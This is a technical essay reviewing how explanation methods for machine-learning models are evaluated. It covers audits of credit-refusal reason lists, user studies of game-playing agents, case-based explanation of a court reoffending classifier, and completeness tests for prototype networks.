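A useful later example of a whole-dataset audit comes from lending. US lenders must give the main reasons when they refuse someone credit, and they often list the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. Such a list is a template, though Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) do not use the term in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*. They generated lists of up to four features for every refused applicant in three public datasets, then checked whether changing any one listed feature, within the limits of what a person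 can change, could get the applicant approved.

The results for logistic regression were poor:

| Dataset | Refused applicants for whom one change could be enough | LIME lists with no such feature | SHAP lists with no such feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | 41.0% | 92.7% | 77.3% |
| german | 74.2% | 91.7% | 100.0% |
| givemecredit | 72.4% | 65.5% | 46.8% |

These figures separate the failures due to the model from those due to the template. In the heloc data, 59.0% of refused applicants could not have changed the result by changing any single feature, so no list of separate features could have passed the test for them. SHAP's lists failed for 77.3%. The difference, 18.3% of refused applicants, had at least one feature that could have changed the result, but SHAP's list left it out. For LIME, the corresponding figure is 33.7%.

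A list that fails this test may still be accurate. For example, age may have counted most against an applicant, even though the applicant can't change it. Cheon and colleagues accept that SHAP and LIME can identify the main reasons for a decision. Their audit measures whether the lists help people get a different decision, which is only one of the law's purposes.

Cheon and colleagues propose a template that lists only features that could change the result. All the listed features pass the test because the template leaves out any that would fail. It gives no list to 59.0% of refused applicants in the heloc data, so its perfect score needs to be reported with the share of applicants who get an explanation, 41.0%. Unlike Dodge and Burnett's alternative, this template does not create a false impression by leaving things out. Cheon and colleagues also suggest telling applicants when they would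 have to change several features together, and alerting developers or regulators when no change would work.

They also faulted the lists for omitting information. In one dataset, a more complex model would approve an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 only if that income fell by at least 581. A list that gave "monthly income" as a reason, without indicating that it was too high, would probably lead this applicant to try to earn more.

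Overall rates can hide differences between groups of people. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) looks for gender disparities in the faithfulness, robustness and complexity of post-hoc explanations. A developer could similarly calculate the self-refutation rate for each racial group in the court data.

The ranking of methods can also change with the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split records from an income dataset into two groups, one with more high earners than the other. Anchors, a method that explains predictions with simple rules, had the highest consistency in one group (0.934), while SHAP had the highest in the other (0.885). A template's score from one court may therefore not hold in another court with different defendants, even if the model is the same.

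Some templates also need far more test data than others. Dasgupta and colleagues can estimate consistency only from explanations that occur at least twice. In one experiment, a decision tree with 2,048 branches served as both the model and the explanation, so the true score was 100%. With 4,300 test records, the estimate reached only 90%, because many explanations had appeared once or not at all. The court template is much easier to check because it can produce at most 200 different explanations.

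The problem is worse for outsiders who have only a collection of decisions and explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of records these outsiders need grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the data that each explanation covers, which can be tiny. In an artificial example with d features, they show that a linear explanation of certain cases must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the region it covers or cover no more than 3^(1−d) of the data. With 21 features, that limit is about one case in 3.5 billion. They conclude that an auditor in this position needs more access to the model.

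## Why user studies may not be enough to judge a template

A program can count how many of a template's explanations refute themselves, but a developer needs a user study to find out whether a judge who reads one will notice. Dodge and Burnett think user studies have limits that make them a poor way to judge a whole template, and they base much of this view on a study they helped run.

### The argument

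Dodge and Burnett's argument has five premises:

1. People's results depend on who they are as well as on the explanation. A scientist could explain quantum computing well to another scientist, and the same words would fail with a child.
2. Some test questions are so easy, or so hard, that explanations make no visible difference.
3. A wrong prediction earns no credit, however close it was.
4. Each person sees only a few of the explanations that a template can produce.
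5. Designers face more choices than anyone could test with users, such as how many similar people a case-based explanation should show.

They conclude that user studies work for judging one or a few explanations, but that judging templates may require goodness methods, which assess an explanation without having a user perform a task. They call this a hypothesis and present goodness methods as a complement to user studies.

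Dodge and Burnett also believed that most XAI research already relied on users. Counts by Suh and colleagues and by Nauta and colleagues suggest that it did not, but the argument doesn't depend on whether it did.

The premises about difficulty and partial credit concern the prediction task, in which people see explanations and then predict what the model will do next. Researchers like this task because someone who understands a model should be able to predict its behavior, and because predictions can be checked against the model's actual output.

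### The game study behind the premises

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested explanations of an AI agent that plays a simple war game. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map and must attack one of four quadrants. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends suffer damage. It learned to play by trial and error over 30,000 games. For each possible attack, it estimates the points it will earn from then on, and it picks the attack with the highest total:

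Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here s is the state of the game, a is an attack, and Q_c is the expected number of points of type c, such as points for destroying an enemy fort. There are six types.

One explanation showed these six numbers as bars for each attack. The other used heatmaps to mark the objects that most influenced the estimates. The researchers randomly assigned 124 people, none of whom studied computer science, to see the bars, the heatmaps, both or neither. In a two-hour session, each person predicted 14 decisions. They saw each explanation only after predicting the decision, so explanations could help only by teaching them something they could apply to later decisions.

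No group was clearly best at prediction, and nobody seemed to improve with practice. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the longer account, shows that the results varied greatly from one decision to the next.

| Decisions | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of the people without explanations were right |
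| 6, 9 and 11 | People with both explanations did worst, and people with neither did best |
| 10 and 12 | No group did better than guessing (25%) |
| 3, 4 and 7 | Both groups with bars did better than both groups without them |

Any average over the 14 decisions mixes these effects together, and Anderson and colleagues think that they cancelled each other out.

Dodge and Burnett cite decision 4 as one where accuracy was nearly 0% in every group, which overstates how badly people did. Anderson and colleagues report that 77% of people got it wrong, which leaves 23%, and also that 19 people, or 15%, got it right. The 23% and 15% don't match, but neither is close to zero.

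An accuracy of 15% is still informative because it is below the 25% expected from guessing, and people who do worse than guessing usually share a wrong idea. Here, most expected the agent to attack an enemy tank that was weak or was threatening a friendly city, but the agent ignored enemy tanks whenever it had another enemy to attack. The bars seem to have helped some people see this. A designer could learn a lot from decision 4, even though someone comparing only overall scores would see it as too hard a question.

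The same study found a difference that did not appear in the prediction scores. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and researchers scored their answers. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Only eight people noticed that the agent gave too much weight to avoiding damage to its own side, and all eight had seen the bars. So Anderson and colleagues' results are evidence that this prediction task failed to separate the explanations, but weaker evidence against user studies in general, since one of the two tests showed a benefit.

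However, people who saw the bars reported significantly more mental effort than people who saw only heatmaps. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

The study was also too small to say much about single decisions. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

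n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the typical share of correct answers and d is the difference between two groups. If about half the answers are right, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes 400 people per group. Anderson and colleagues had about 31, so on any one decision they could reliably detect only differences of about 36 points or more. Averaging over all 14 decisions lowers this to roughly 10 points, but the opposing effects cancel in the average.

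### Credit for near misses

In Anderson and colleagues' game, a guess has a one in four chance of being right. Many AI systems choose among far more options, so almost every prediction of what they will choose is wrong. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by giving partial credit. Dodge and Burnett are co-authors, so the paper is partly an attempt to repair a method they had criticised.

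The idea is to use the agent's own scores for the options it did not choose. Loss in value is the difference between the agent's score for its own choice and its score for the option the person predicted:

LV = V(â) − V(a)

Here â is the agent's choice, a is the person's prediction, and V is the agent's score. Loss in rank is the number of places between â and a when the options are sorted by V from best to worst. A correct prediction has zero loss on both measures.

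Koujalgi and colleagues used an expanded version of noughts and crosses, played on 36 squares, in which a player needs four in a row to win. The agent scores each square by its estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing. A participant might choose the agent's second-best square for both of their first two predictions.

| | Score of best square | Score of second-best square | Loss in rank | Loss in value |
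|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prediction | 0.2118 | 0.2009 | 1 | 0.0109 |
| Second prediction | 0.2438 | 0.2011 | 1 | 0.0427 |

The two mistakes have the same loss in rank, but the second has about four times the loss in value because the agent had a much clearer preference there. Right-or-wrong scoring would give both mistakes zero, the same score as the worst square on the board.

The researchers randomly assigned 86 people to eight groups, which saw none, some or all of three displays of the agent's scores. After watching the agent play, each person made four predictions. The number of people who got each prediction exactly right was 10, 3, 3 and 80, respectively. With 36 squares, blind guessing would produce two or three correct answers among 86 people, so the results for the second and third predictions were about what chance would produce. However, 62% of people gave the same wrong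 answer to the second prediction, and the agent ranked that square among its top four. Most people had a good idea of which squares the agent ranked highly, but right-or-wrong scoring didn't show this.

But partial credit did little to separate the explanations. On the second and third predictions, it moved most people from the bottom of the scale to near the top, so their scores were still similar. The fourth prediction was a winning move that almost everybody saw. Koujalgi and colleagues accept that this kind of crowding is real and that no scoring rule should remove it.

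They found one significant difference, in loss in rank on the first prediction (p = 0.042). Each group had only about 11 people, and the group that saw two of the displays together did worse than the others, losing an average of 15.4 places, compared with 10.6 for people without explanations. This could easily be chance. If explanations made no difference, four separate tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 nearly one time in five. The pattern is also odd, because people who saw either of these displays alone lost only about 7 places, and so did people who saw both plus the third.

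Koujalgi and colleagues then rescored Anderson and colleagues' data in a way that separates small errors from large ones. On the first decision, the agent's estimates for the four quadrants were 31, −28, −284 and −313, so a wrong prediction could lose between 59 and 344 points, depending on the quadrant. The groups still did not differ significantly in either value (p = 0.87) or rank (p = 0.59). The lack of partial credit was a fault in the original scoring, but it can't be the main reason Anderson and colleagues' study had no winner.

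Partial credit also lets good players score well without learning anything about this particular agent, because they tend to predict strong moves. A comparison with a group that saw no explanations can account for this, but any one person's score is still hard to interpret.

The method adds little for the court model because the model has only two possible outputs. A judge who wrongly predicts "will not reoffend" can't get partial credit for being close.

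### A popular explanation that misled people

Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, learned more from the same measure by looking at each prediction separately. They compared two versions of an interface that explained a game-playing agent, again in an expanded form of noughts and crosses. An AI team had revised the second version to suit people with a wider range of problem-solving approaches. Sixty-nine people used one version or the other and made 17 predictions over three games.

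The versions appeared to differ on only one of the 17 predictions when scored as right or wrong, and on six when scored by loss in value. The researchers saw these differences in charts, and with 17 charts, some could be accidental. But the participants' comments and choices suggested a cause.

The revised version had a new explanation called "Top 5 Moves", which listed the five squares the agent had scored highest on its most recent move. Over a third of the people who had it said it was useful. On three of the six predictions, the game was going much as before, so the agent's next move was likely to be on the old list. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game and the list was out of date. People with the list then chose wrong squares that were on it significantly more often than people who had never seen it.

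A user study found this fault in the template. A check on soundness would have passed the list, because every number in it was true, and people's comments were favourable. Now that the study has shown what to count, a program could measure how common the fault is by running the agent through thousands of games and counting how often the next move is on the previous list. This would cover far more positions than 69 people will ever see.

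### Differences between people

The same data give some support to the premise that results depend on the person. Women predicted significantly better than men with both versions of the interface, as measured by loss in value. On the last of the 17 predictions, the revision had opposite effects on people with different approaches to technology, such as those who avoid risk and those who don't.

Such variation does not make a comparison unfair if researchers assign people at random, because enthusiasts and bored participants should then be spread about evenly over the groups. The variation still adds noise, which larger groups reduce. Researchers can also let each person use both explanations and compare that person's results with each. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports such a study with only 20 people, who answered questions about how a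 team of AI agents coordinated. On average, they got 4.25 of 6 questions right with a new kind of summary and 3.1 with an older kind, a significant difference.

Random assignment in a user study doesn't ensure that its results apply to other kinds of people. We may learn little about judges from a study of students, for example, but this is hardly a reason to prefer measures that leave people out. If an explanation works for a scientist and fails with a child, its quality depends on the audience, and a single quality score would hide this.

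User studies, like exams, can have questions that are too easy or too hard. To avoid this, researchers can try out the questions on a few people first and keep those that about half get right. However, an explanation that helps with these moderately hard cases may make no difference to the easy ones that users mostly meet.

### Which cases people see

Dodge and Burnett compare a user study to looking at a vast expanse of behaviour through a tiny peephole. The comparison fits one participant better than a whole study, since 76 people who each see 14 cases can cover all 1,056 defendants in the court test set. A judge could also read many more than 14 case-based explanations in two hours, because each is only a few lines long, while Anderson and colleagues allowed at least eight minutes for each decision.

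Longer exposure may also matter because people can learn within a session. Anderson and colleagues saw no learning over 14 decisions, but in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), a study of heatmaps for a program that plays Pac-Man, participants' accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

Rare faults are harder to study. Suppose 1% of a template's explanations have an m(x) near zero. Someone who sees 14 random cases has only a 13% chance of seeing at least one of them. Dividing the test set among many people ensures that somebody sees each of these cases, but one reading of each is not enough to learn how such explanations affect people.

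The researchers could instead choose the cases. Dodge and Burnett mention one way of doing this, by Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. A state, meaning a situation that an AI agent might face, is critical if the agent's best action is much better than its average action:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

Q is again the agent's estimate of its future reward, and t is a threshold. Suppose a self-driving car is on an empty road, and its Q values for four ways of steering are 10, 9, 9 and 8. The best is 1 above the average. If instead a car in front is braking and the values are 10, 0, 0 and −2, the best is 8 above the average. With a threshold of 5, only the second situation is critical.

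Huang and colleagues trained two agents to steer a simulated car. The agents crashed about equally often, but the worse one failed in some simple situations. Sixty people saw each agent either in ten critical states, in ten randomly chosen states, or driving for a minute. They then rated how likely they would be to take over the steering in a set of new situations. People who had seen critical states were significantly more willing to take over from the worse agent (p = 0.001), while the other two groups did not distinguish between the agents. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but most of those differences were not significant.

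The method depends on which states the agent treats as critical. A car that has not learned to stop at red lights may not treat a red light as critical, so the user would have to notice that it is missing. In an earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues with 72 people and the game Pong, people rated an agent much lower when it took a wrong action in a critical state, but not significantly lower when an important state was missing from the set. Readers of Dodge and Burnett's deliberately bad template might also not notice that it leaves out 60 of the 80 matching people.

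There are other reasons to be cautious about summarising an agent by its critical states. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents can behave alike in the most important states even if one is much better overall. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found eight works that use such summaries, and their definitions of "critical" vary. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) predicts that people will learn little from critical states about how an agent behaves once conditions change.

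For judging a template, the cases that matter are those in which the explanation might fail, which are not necessarily those in which the model's choice matters most. A run over the whole test set identifies them. A developer could sort the court explanations into convincing, unsupported and self-refuting ones, show users plenty of each, and then weight the results by how common each group is:

template score = Σ wₖ × scoreₖ

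Here wₖ is group k's share of the test set and scoreₖ is how well users did with explanations from that group. Suppose the shares are 70%, 25% and 5%, and users answer 80%, 60% and 30% of questions correctly. The template's score is 72.5%. The plain average of the three scores would be 57%, because it gives self-refuting explanations far more weight than their share of the test set.

With this design, a user study can judge a template as long as a program has sorted the explanations first, but the developer still has to know which groups to look for. For example, a developer who didn't think to draw the right histogram would have missed Hamid and colleagues' out-of-date lists.

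### More designs than studies

The number of possible designs is the hardest of the five problems to work around. Five yes-or-no choices about a template give 2⁵ = 32 versions. With 30 people per version, a full comparison would need 960 people.

Researchers can reduce this number by varying all five choices at once. If they assign each of 200 people at random to one of the 32 versions, about 100 people will see each option for every choice, and the same data can be used to estimate the average effect of each choice. But this works well only if the choices do not affect one another much. Anderson and colleagues' two explanations did affect one another, since the combination was the worst condition on some decisions.

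It also assumes that people are easy to recruit. Students and online workers may be, but few developers could find 200 judges. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes studies of real-world uses as time-consuming, and reports that popular explanation methods did not help people make better decisions in those uses. A developer can therefore test only a few templates with the people who will use them, and needs another way to choose those few.

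### Measuring the explanation itself

Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also doubts that user studies are enough. While Dodge and Burnett worry that these studies will miss real differences, Rosenfeld worries that they will find benefits that aren't there, because researchers may design a study in a way that confirms what they already believe. Rosenfeld sees the greatest risk in studies of explanations that misdescribe the model.

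Rosenfeld proposes four measures that need no users:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| D | The loss in performance from using a model that people can read instead of the black box |
| R | The number of rules in the explanation |
| F | The number of features used to build the explanation |
| S | How stable the explanation is when the data change slightly |

The measures for rules and features are penalties, calculated as λ × (size − c), where c is the size at which there is no penalty and λ is the penalty for each rule or feature beyond c. With λ = 0.005 and c = 1, an explanation with five rules has a penalty of 0.02. If a black box is 99.5% accurate and a readable model is 95.5% accurate, the difference, D, is 0.04, and the developer has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of readability.

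D has a flaw as a measure of explanations. Rosenfeld treats two models as equivalent if D is zero, but models with equal accuracy can have different outputs. For example, two models could each classify 90 of 100 defendants correctly but make their mistakes on different people. They would then disagree on 20 defendants, so one would be a poor explanation of the other.

Rosenfeld also claims that the four measures cannot suffer from confirmation bias. But bias can still enter through the choice of λ and c, because a researcher who favours long explanations can set a low penalty for length. Rosenfeld suggests using further user studies to set these values. The proposal therefore relies less on users but still needs them, since only users can show how many rules are too many.

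In *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) make similar complaints but draw the opposite conclusion, that the field needs better user studies. They examined 607 XAI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found, and judged that most lacked reproducibility and a discussion of their limitations. They reason that explanations exist to meet society's needs and that studies with people are key to showing whether they do.

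Both remedies are reasonable, but the limits of user studies do not make goodness measures valid. A self-refutation rate could be unrelated to whether judges understand the model, even though it covers every case in the test set, costs almost nothing and isn't affected by fatigue.

Several of the complaints about user studies also apply to judgments of goodness. People who rate explanations without a task also disagree with one another, as the raters of the Explanation Scorecard did at first. Speith counted nearly 250 properties, a longer list than any available for user studies. To choose among them, a developer has to know what the explanation is for. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, thinks that XAI has never established this well, and that this is one reason methods become popular and later turn out to mislead people.

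Dodge and Burnett say that today's goodness methods need more rigour and better measurement. Their argument is strongest as a case for developing goodness measures, and it gives no reason to trust any particular one. Some of its premises are also stronger than others. A program can examine more cases and designs than any group of users, but it has no comparable advantage in dealing with differences between people, because it avoids them only by ignoring the audience.

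They also warn of what can happen when designers give up on rigorous testing, and borrow the term "I methodology" for designers' relying solely on their own views of what users need and how users will behave. User interface designers have faced this problem for decades and have developed guidelines and structured inspections, such as going through a task step by step as a new user would. These help, but a designer who is sure that judges want short explanations could still weight brevity heavily and choose the template that mentions only the agreeing cases, without testing it with a judge who would have asked about the others.

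## Case-based explanation as a test of the approach

Dodge (2022), in *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, conjectures that case-based explanation is a bad idea unless the model works by nearest neighbours or in a similar way. A nearest-neighbour model labels a new case by a vote among the most similar training cases. If 9 of the 15 past defendants most similar to a new defendant reoffended, the model predicts that the new defendant will reoffend. An explanation that reports those two numbers describes exactly how the model made its prediction.

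Few models work like this. Dodge cites a 2021 survey by Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, which had no separate category for nearest neighbours, and everything outside its named categories came to 3.3%. The conjecture would therefore rule out case-based explanation for almost all models. The evidence for the conjecture includes self-refuting explanations from a single court classifier.

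Dodge argues that users dislike these explanations, that distance between cases means different things in different places, that the evidence is too weak for the claim it supports, and that the method needs training data that people are allowed to see. Leake (2022) replied to all four arguments later that year in *Case-Based Explanation*. Leake works on case-based reasoning, which solves new problems by reusing and adapting solutions to old ones.

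### Whether users dislike it

The first argument relies heavily on Binns and colleagues, who asked people about invented customers and employees a computer had turned down. In one online experiment, 325 people judged 12 decisions each. They were split into groups of 65, and each group saw either one style of explanation for all 12 decisions or no explanation. In another, 65 people read about a person rejected by four lenders or four insurers, each of which gave a different style of explanation. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements such as that the process was fair or that the person deserved the outcome.

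The style of explanation made little difference when people saw only one. When they could compare styles, they consistently rated case-based explanations below sensitivity explanations for fairness of process and for whether the decision used appropriate factors. For loans, they also thought the outcome was less deserved. Case-based explanations scored below the other two styles only occasionally, so Dodge overstates the results when he calls them the worst of the four.

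Leake points out that if people dislike a style of explanation mainly when comparing it with others, this may not matter to a system that offers only one style. He puts more weight on the choice of task. Car accidents depend so much on chance that Claire's accident is poor evidence about Sarah, and people were right to be sceptical. He would expect cases to work better for valuing houses, since similar houses usually have similar prices. A participant in Binns and colleagues' study made much the same objection about a promotion, saying that Joel's bad performance didn't mean Jing would perform badly too.

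But the template is partly at fault. The explanation mentioned "thousands of similar cases" and then described only one. If it had included how many of those drivers had accidents, it could have been informative even though accidents depend on chance.

The court template does include counts. Dodge and colleagues tested it with 160 online workers in the United States, divided among four styles of explanation and two classifiers that were each about 67% accurate. Each worker rated, from 1 to 7, how fairly the software had made each of six predictions. Case-based explanations scored lower than input-influence (p = 0.06) and demographic (p = 0.08) explanations. Neither difference reached the usual threshold for significance, and both appeared only after the researchers accounted for workers' existing views on machine learning and on the use of race.

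Low ratings may also reflect well on the template. One participant thought a prediction unfair because it compared the defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended. That is a sensible reaction to a classifier that gets one prediction in three wrong. A list of the model's weights would not have shown this participant how weak the evidence was.

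The choice of cases probably also made the template look worse. Two of the six predictions each person saw were about defendants from the roughly 2% whose prediction would flip if only their race changed. These defendants lie very close to the decision boundary, where the matching people are likely to be evenly split.

In Dodge's remaining study, *Evaluating XAI* (2021), van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues asked healthy volunteers to imagine that they had diabetes and to choose between a higher and a lower dose of insulin. An invented system advised them on which dose to choose. One group also read a rule, such as the temperature at which the advice would change. Another group read about two past situations, a similar one in which the same advice had proved correct and a different one in which the opposite advice had proved correct. A third group got no explanation.

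The researchers ran two experiments with 45 people each. In the first, neither rules nor examples significantly improved people's predictions of the system's advice in new situations. Only rules helped them identify the factor that had decided the advice.

In the second experiment, the advice was right only two thirds of the time, and participants could learn this from feedback during practice. In the 30 test decisions that followed, participants shown examples (p < 0.001) and participants shown rules (p = 0.049) both followed the advice more often than those given no explanation, but neither group made significantly more correct decisions.

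There were only two doses to choose from, so following an extra piece of good advice added a correct decision, and following an extra piece of bad advice removed one. If someone followed six more pieces of advice but made the same number of correct decisions, three of the extra pieces must have been good and three bad.

Dodge describes this as essentially no effect from case-based explanation "other than misleading users". But the rules misled people too, and participants said that the examples inspired trust, which does not suggest dislike. The insulin examples always included a similar situation in which the advice had been right, so they could never count against the advice, whereas the court template reports conflicting cases. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that this caused the different reactions, but the insulin examples still persuaded people to take bad advice.

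Too few studies exist to settle how users generally react to case-based explanations. Leake cites experiments in which people responded well to them. Dodge cites a survey by Keane and Kenny, who found adequate user tests in fewer than five of 1,102 papers on explanation by example.

### What counts as similar

Dodge's second argument is that the same distance between two people can matter to the prediction in one case and not in another. Suppose a classifier predicts reoffending for anyone with at least four prior convictions, and a template reports on people within one conviction of the defendant. If the defendant has ten convictions, all of these people get the same prediction, but if the defendant has three, those with four get the opposite one.

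Missing features add to the problem, because people with similar records may differ in ways nobody recorded. The insurer knew Sarah's mileage but not, say, how much she drank or how willing she was to take risks. If it had known either, a different customer might have ranked as the most similar.

Leake accepts that these difficulties are real, but answers that researchers have found good ways to represent cases in many fields, and that a system can explain how it judged similarity. Such an explanation would help with the decision boundary, since a judge could read that the comparison group included people with the opposite prediction. It could not supply a feature missing from the records, but missing features also weaken the classifier and every other explanation of it. Dodge argues only that case-based explanations suffer more, because they depend on distance.

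The court template counts people whose recorded features are identical to the defendant's. This mostly avoids the first difficulty, but it can't avoid the second. One of Dodge and colleagues' participants recognized this when they questioned whether anyone would be identical if the comparison included more factors.

### Evidence about the defendant and evidence about the model

Dodge's third argument uses the legal idea of a burden of proof, which ranges from speculation to absolute certainty. Deciding whether a system is fit for its purpose requires strong evidence, and a handful of similar cases is weak evidence. Dodge also cites the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks because "That's where the money is". Sutton's answer is about the banks rather than the robber, just as "6 of 10 identical people reoffended" is about the records rather than the classifier.

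Whether the evidence is too weak depends on the claim it is meant to support. The 6 out of 10 figure is modest evidence that Iliana will reoffend, but almost no evidence of how the classifier reached its prediction. A sensitivity explanation can describe the classifier exactly but give no reason to think the prediction will come true. The styles that Dodge prefers would therefore also be inadequate for a judge who wanted to know whether to believe a prediction.

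Leake similarly distinguishes trust in an answer from trust in a system, and sorts case-based explanations into four variants. The last column shows how each variant applies to the court.

| Variant | Search for cases tied to the model's reasoning | Relevance of the cases explained | Court example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | No | Counts people with the same recorded features |
| Coupled | Yes | No | Finds similar people, giving each feature the importance the classifier gives it |
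| Relevance explained | No | Yes | Counts the same people and states what the comparison covers |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Uses the classifier's priorities and states them |

Leake thinks any of the four variants can support trust in an answer, provided similar cases have similar outcomes and the past cases are accurate and numerous enough. Only the two coupled variants can support trust in the system. One coupled design is the twin system, which pairs a neural network with a search for similar cases based on the factors the network uses.

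Even on this reply, Dodge is right that the basic variant can't show how a model works. The reply's condition about similar outcomes also fits the court data poorly, because people with identical records often have different outcomes. However, a judge can see this unpredictability from counts but not from a single case.

The fourth argument is that a developer may no longer have the training data, or may have no right to show it. Even anonymous records can identify someone through a combination of details such as birth date, race and location. The court template shows only totals, but if it reported that one person matched and that person reoffended, a reader who recognised the description would learn about that person's criminal record. Leake replies that privacy needs more research and that other kinds of explanation can also reveal confidential information, such as what a company's model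 has learned. Both points are fair, but they concern where a developer may use a template, not whether its explanations are good.

### Cases that determine the prediction

Later researchers have tried to connect the cases more closely to the model. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, mark the part of an image that mattered most to a neural network, then search similar training images for a matching part. In one example, the network labels a pot pie decorated with lemons as "lemon". The explanation shows a box around a lemon on the pie and another around the pulp of a lemon in a training image.

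In the experiment, 163 people saw 24 wrong labels and 8 correct ones. Each label came with a similar training image, and half of the wrong ones also had boxes. The boxes had little effect overall. In a later analysis of ambiguous errors like the pie in one of the two sets of images, the boxes made people rate the wrong labels as slightly more correct, with the average rising from 2.83 to 3.04 out of 5. The one-tailed p-value was 0.036, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.07.

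Kenny and colleagues regard the higher ratings as appropriate because there are lemons in the picture. That is reasonable for the pie, but the result is weak evidence for highlighting. It could equally mean that better-looking explanations make errors seem more acceptable.

A more radical approach is to use the cases to make the prediction. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) trains a neural network, then passes its learned features to a simple case-based model, which gives the final answer. If that model is nearest neighbours, the explanation can list the training examples used in the vote. Across seven language models and two datasets, accuracy was largely comparable with that of the original networks. People can also contest a decision by identifying which training examples would have to be removed to change it.

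This satisfies Dodge's conjecture, at least for the last step. The neural network still determines which examples count as close, and a reader who sees the votes may not know why those examples were included.

A model that reasons from cases can also produce misleading explanations. A prototype network compares parts of an image with prototypes, which are parts of training images, and adds up weighted similarity scores. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two kinds of penguin.

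| Prototype | Similarity, first image | Similarity, second image | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The first image scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. The second scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so it predicts an emperor. If the template shows only the most similar prototype, both images get the same explanation, a royal beak with a score of 8. The second explanation is self-contradictory, because its only evidence for an emperor penguin is a royal penguin's beak.

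This explanation is sound, because the network did find a royal beak and use it. It fails because it is incomplete, although Dodge attributes self-refutation to a lack of soundness. A nearest-neighbour model could have the same problem if its template showed only one of 15 neighbours.

Soria and colleagues measured how incomplete such explanations are. They added prototypes to each explanation, starting with the most similar, until they could prove that no image with those scores would get a different label. This took an average of 9 prototypes for handwritten digits, 25 for cars and 239 for birds. The original explanations show a fixed number of prototypes, typically about ten, but the average needed was above 10 for every dataset except the digits. They conclude that nearly all of the original explanations are misleading for the networks they tested.

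That conclusion is too strong. An average above 10 prototypes does not mean that nearly every explanation needs more than 10, and for correctly labelled cars the average was only 12. The proof also has to cover combinations of scores that real photographs may never produce. A list of prototypes that doesn't guarantee the prediction can still be true, and useful to someone who doesn't need a guarantee. The results do show that readers usually can't be certain of the label from ten prototypes.

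A follow-up paper, *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026), applied the same test to other prototype networks. The table gives the average number of prototypes needed for three of them.

| Network | Birds | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 199 | 99 |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 135 | 131 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 95 | 257 | 63 |

ProtoPNet needed about 17 times as many prototypes as PIP-Net for birds, although the two were almost equally accurate. For pets, PIP-Net needed more than ProtoPNet. The method for choosing what to show was the same throughout, so neither the template nor the network alone accounts for the results.

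### What self-refutation can rule out

To reject a template outright, a developer needs to find a fault that persists whichever model the template is used to explain. A self-refutation rate can't establish such a fault because it depends on the model. The 16% rate for the court template came from one classifier, and the rate would be zero for a model that always predicted the majority outcome among the people the template reports. The explanations could still be weak, for example when only 8 of the 15 people reported had the majority outcome.

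The fixed parts of a template give better grounds for rejecting it than false wording does. A template that counts only the agreeing cases would hide disagreement whatever model it was used with, whereas the developer can correct false wording and keep the counts.

A high self-refutation rate can justify rejecting a template for a particular model if another way of choosing cases would lower the rate without hiding disagreement. But if the rate is high because the model's predictions conflict with the records, replacing the case-based template with a sensitivity template would bring the rate to zero without changing any predictions. The defendant would still face the same doubtful prediction, but the judge would no longer be warned about it.

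Whether to reject the court template depends on what the judge needs to know. It is unsuitable for explaining how the classifier works, and would be even if none of its explanations were self-refuting. It may still be suitable for helping a judge decide whether to rely on a prediction. If the classifier predicts that someone will reoffend, but only 20 of 80 matching people did, the judge has good reason to re-examine the prediction.

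Neither Binns and colleagues nor Dodge and colleagues tested that use, because they asked whether decisions seemed fair. A better test would resemble the second insulin experiment. Judges would see correct and incorrect predictions, some with the counts and some without. The template would pass if the counts led them to reject more of the incorrect predictions without rejecting more of the correct ones.

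The developer could also reject only the part of the template that shows the single most similar person when nobody matches exactly. One person's outcome is weak evidence about a defendant in data this unpredictable, and telling the judge that there is no comparable group would be better.

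## What makes a measure reliable and valid

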